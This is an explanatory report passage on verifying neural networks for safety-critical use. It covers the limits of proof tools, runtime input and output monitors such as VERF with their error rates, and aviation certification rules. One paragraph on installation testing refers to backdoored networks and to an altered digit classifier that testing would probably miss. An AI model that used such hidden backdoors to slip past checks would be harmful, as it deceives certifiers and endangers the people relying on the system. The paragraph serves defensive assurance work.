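- A model of 32-bit arithmetic, written in Lean bit by bit, gives the exact result followed by correct rounding, as long as no number overflows.

The proofs don't show that a real processor matches the arithmetic model. Users still have to trust Lean's own fast floating-point numbers, the graphics-processor routines and an outside library for functions such as the exponential. George and colleagues state these assumptions, so an engineer at least knows what to test.

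TorchLean is much slower and weaker than specialised verifiers. Of 30 digit-classification properties, Lean's own bounds proved 6, and an outside solver reported proving 13. Those 13 count as TorchLean results only after Lean has rechecked them. Even the 6 depend on the processor, because the checking program used Lean's fast numbers. The bit-by-bit model avoids this dependence but is very slow. One step in designing a controller took 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds with the model, roughly 80,000 times as long.

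### Checking that a live input is in the domain

Even if the program computes exactly what the proof describes, the certificate covers only inputs in its domain. When the domain is a range for each input, it is easy to check that the inputs are inside it. For the 118-bus grid with 99 loads, each between 60% and 100% of its maximum, the check takes 198 comparisons, two per load. If the meters can be off by one percentage point and the true loads must also be in range, the program should accept only readings from 61% to 99%.

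A range check can miss a failed sensor, depending on how the programmer writes it. Such a sensor often delivers "not a number", a special floating-point value for which every ordering comparison is false. A program that rejects readings below 60 or above 100 lets this value through, while one that accepts only readings of at least 60 and at most 100 stops it.

Some domains also restrict combinations of inputs. In the 2019 study of grid classifiers, the third generator had to be able to balance the grid, which a program can check with one more sum. The system also needs a safe fallback for inputs that fail any check. A grid operator can switch to a conventional solver, but an aircraft must keep flying while someone looks into the problem.

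A range check is of little use for local robustness, where the domain consists of small balls around stored examples. A newly written digit almost never matches a stored one to within the permitted change in every pixel. In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, part of the University of York's guidance on this problem, Grese and Pasareanu suggest larger regions. A program groups stored examples with the same label into clusters. A verifier then finds how far from the centre of each cluster the network's answer stays the same. In operation, the system measures the distance from a new input to the centres and relies on the network only if the input falls in a verified region.

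This is quick, but a verified region can contain unsafe states that nobody sampled, as with the machine that becomes unsafe at 0.60.

A system could also use Murray's certifier to compute a new certificate for each input as it arrives. The version without measurements needs up to a few minutes of initial calculation for each network, then 2 to 8 milliseconds per input on a laptop, which is fast enough for many controllers. A successful check would prove that sensor noise up to the chosen radius can't change the answer, but not that the answer is right.

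Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to recognise which camera images are feasible inputs, so it may be more useful to check the network's answer than its input.

### Checking the answer instead

*VERF* (Maggio, Mario and Carlone, 2023) presents an early monitor of this kind, which checks whether an estimate of a camera's position is within a chosen distance ε of the true position. The monitor needs a neural radiance field, a network trained on photographs of a place to render the view from any nearby position.

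One version, VERF-PnP, works in four steps:

1. Render the view from the estimated position, and a second view from a point 2ε to the right.
2. Use the difference between these two views to work out how far away the visible points are, much as two eyes do.
3. Find the same points in the real camera image, and calculate where the camera must have been to see them there.
4. Accept the estimate if that position is within ε of it.

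The other version, VERF-Light, finds the direction of the error but not the distance, then renders a view ε further along in that direction. If the points in the real image have moved less than those in the rendered one, the error is smaller than ε.

Maggio and colleagues ran 1,000 tests in each of three settings: small photographed scenes, a walking robot, and a rocket climbing to 8 kilometres. The tolerance was 5 centimetres for the scenes and the robot, and 40 metres for the rocket.

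| Setting | Version | Wrong estimates accepted | Correct estimates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small scenes | VERF-PnP | 83 of 577 | 8 of 423 |
| Small scenes | VERF-Light | 32 of 577 | 42 of 423 |
| Robot | VERF-PnP | 18 of 579 | 3 of 421 |
| Robot | VERF-Light | 28 of 579 | 10 of 421 |
| Rocket | VERF-PnP | 30 of 740 | 1 of 260 |
| Rocket | VERF-Light | 100 of 740 | 46 of 260 |

Most mistakes on the small scenes and the robot involved estimates whose error was close to the tolerance, where mistakes do the least harm.

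If a robot's position estimate is wrong once in 1,000 times, 100 of every 100,000 estimates are wrong. At VERF-PnP's rates for the robot, the monitor would catch 97 of those 100, but it would also reject about 700 correct estimates. That trade-off is worthwhile if a rejection causes only a short pause, but not if each one triggers an emergency landing.

The rates may be worse in practice. Maggio and colleagues tested the monitor on images used to train the radiance field, and made the wrong estimates by adding random offsets to true positions. A real estimator's errors might follow a pattern that also misleads the monitor. If someone rearranges the room after the photographs are taken, the monitor compares the camera image with the old layout. Maggio and colleagues don't claim that VERF-Light's confidence score is a true probability, so an engineer can't use it as one in a safety calculation.

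Each check takes 0.35 to 0.4 seconds on a graphics processor. At its top speed in the test, 880 kilometres per hour, the rocket travels about 86 metres in 0.35 seconds, twice the tolerance. The verdict applies to where the rocket was when the camera took the picture, so a navigation system has to allow for the delay.

The 2026 pose estimator by Santa Cruz and colleagues also compares the camera's image with a generated one. Its geometric model is easier to analyse than a radiance field, so the comparison is more closely tied to the proof.

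### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation has the most detailed rules for moving from a trained network to an approved one. The main European text is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems work with them as a team. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to each branch of aviation.

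Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, who work for two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, summarise what the guidance requires. Much of it concerns matters that a proof about the network can't settle:

- **Data.** The developer must define what complete, accurate and correctly labelled data means for the task, and check the data against that definition.
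- **Testing.** The developer must measure performance on independent data that reflects operating conditions, and give a numerical bound on how well the results carry over to new inputs.
- **Installation.** The developer must document every change between the trained network and the installed program and show that none makes it worse. New hardware requires a new analysis.
- **Operation.** The system must record data for monitoring and for accident investigations.

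A 2026 paper by EASA for other aviation authorities also lists robustness testing, performance monitoring and control over versions of the system.

An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which the network has to work. It also guides which data the developer collects, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains. The domain describes conditions in the world, such as "daylight landings on dry runways", while the input domain of a proof is a set of lists of numbers. Translating conditions into numbers is easy for a network that receives altitude and weight, but translating them into camera images requires an observation process.

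The installation requirement uses tests to address the gap between proof and program. Tests on the aircraft's computer would expose the backdoored networks of Szász and colleagues if the backdoor was active there, because nearly every answer would be wrong. The same tests would probably miss Murray's altered digit classifier, whose accuracy hardly changed. Testing therefore catches different faults from bounds that include rounding.

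Formal proof is one accepted line of research within this framework. EASA and Collins concluded in *IPC Project ForMuLA* that, for a set of key objectives in the guidance, formal methods can help show that a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended. The report deliberately recommends no particular method or tool.

### The unfinished joint standard

Manufacturers want one standard that authorities on both sides of the Atlantic accept. The European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE International are writing it together, under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, when the two bodies planned to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December and another committee meeting due on 7 December. Supporting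 information and worked examples should follow in mid-2027.

The draft divides the work into two connected stages. The first covers requirements, data, training and verification of the network, and the second covers building the network into the aircraft's software or hardware. Between the two, the developer has to show that the network keeps its performance when it is implemented. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that this can be shown only once the software and hardware are integrated, not by checking each separately.

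The first edition is due to cover only levels C and D on aviation's scale for grading equipment, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The committee has not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B, where a worst-case proof would be most valuable. EASA's initial policy also excludes them.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, thinks the draft contains too much about how developers work and too little about the finished network. It wants developers to set requirements for measurable properties, including the expected error, the statistical confidence in it, the sensitivity to changes in the input and how completely the data covers the valid inputs. A performance certificate could supply several of these directly.

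York's wider method, AMLAS, influenced the joint standard. Developers using AMLAS build a structured safety argument, with separate evidence for the safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. A proof about the network supports one part of that argument.

### Has any approval relied on a network proof?

The best-documented case is a cruise-altitude adviser from Collins. A small neural network replaces a slower algorithm that suggests the best altitude to the pilot, who can ignore the suggestion. Collins "started small", as a company representative puts it in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, and chose this function because a failure would do little harm, which put it at level D.

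Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins described the network's design, operating domain, data, training and test results to the FAA. The FAA then approved an issue paper, a document that specifies what evidence will count towards showing that this network complies. That approval does not cover a finished product, and Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no formal proof among the evidence.

In a talk hosted by MathWorks, a maker of engineering software, Collins presents a method that divides a network's input space into regions and proves that the error stays below a threshold throughout each one. The method is meant for networks that approximate a known function of a few bounded inputs. The cruise-altitude adviser looks like a good candidate, since the original algorithm supplies the ground truth and a range check can catch out-of-range inputs, but the talk's description doesn't link the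 method to the adviser.

As with the tiles and boxes in earlier sections, the number of regions multiplies with each added input. Camera images have thousands of inputs, which is far too many for this method.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to formally approve its first machine-learning systems by the end of 2025. No approved system that relied on a proof about a neural network appears in the public accounts of the European and American programmes. One may exist, because companies keep much of their certification evidence confidential.
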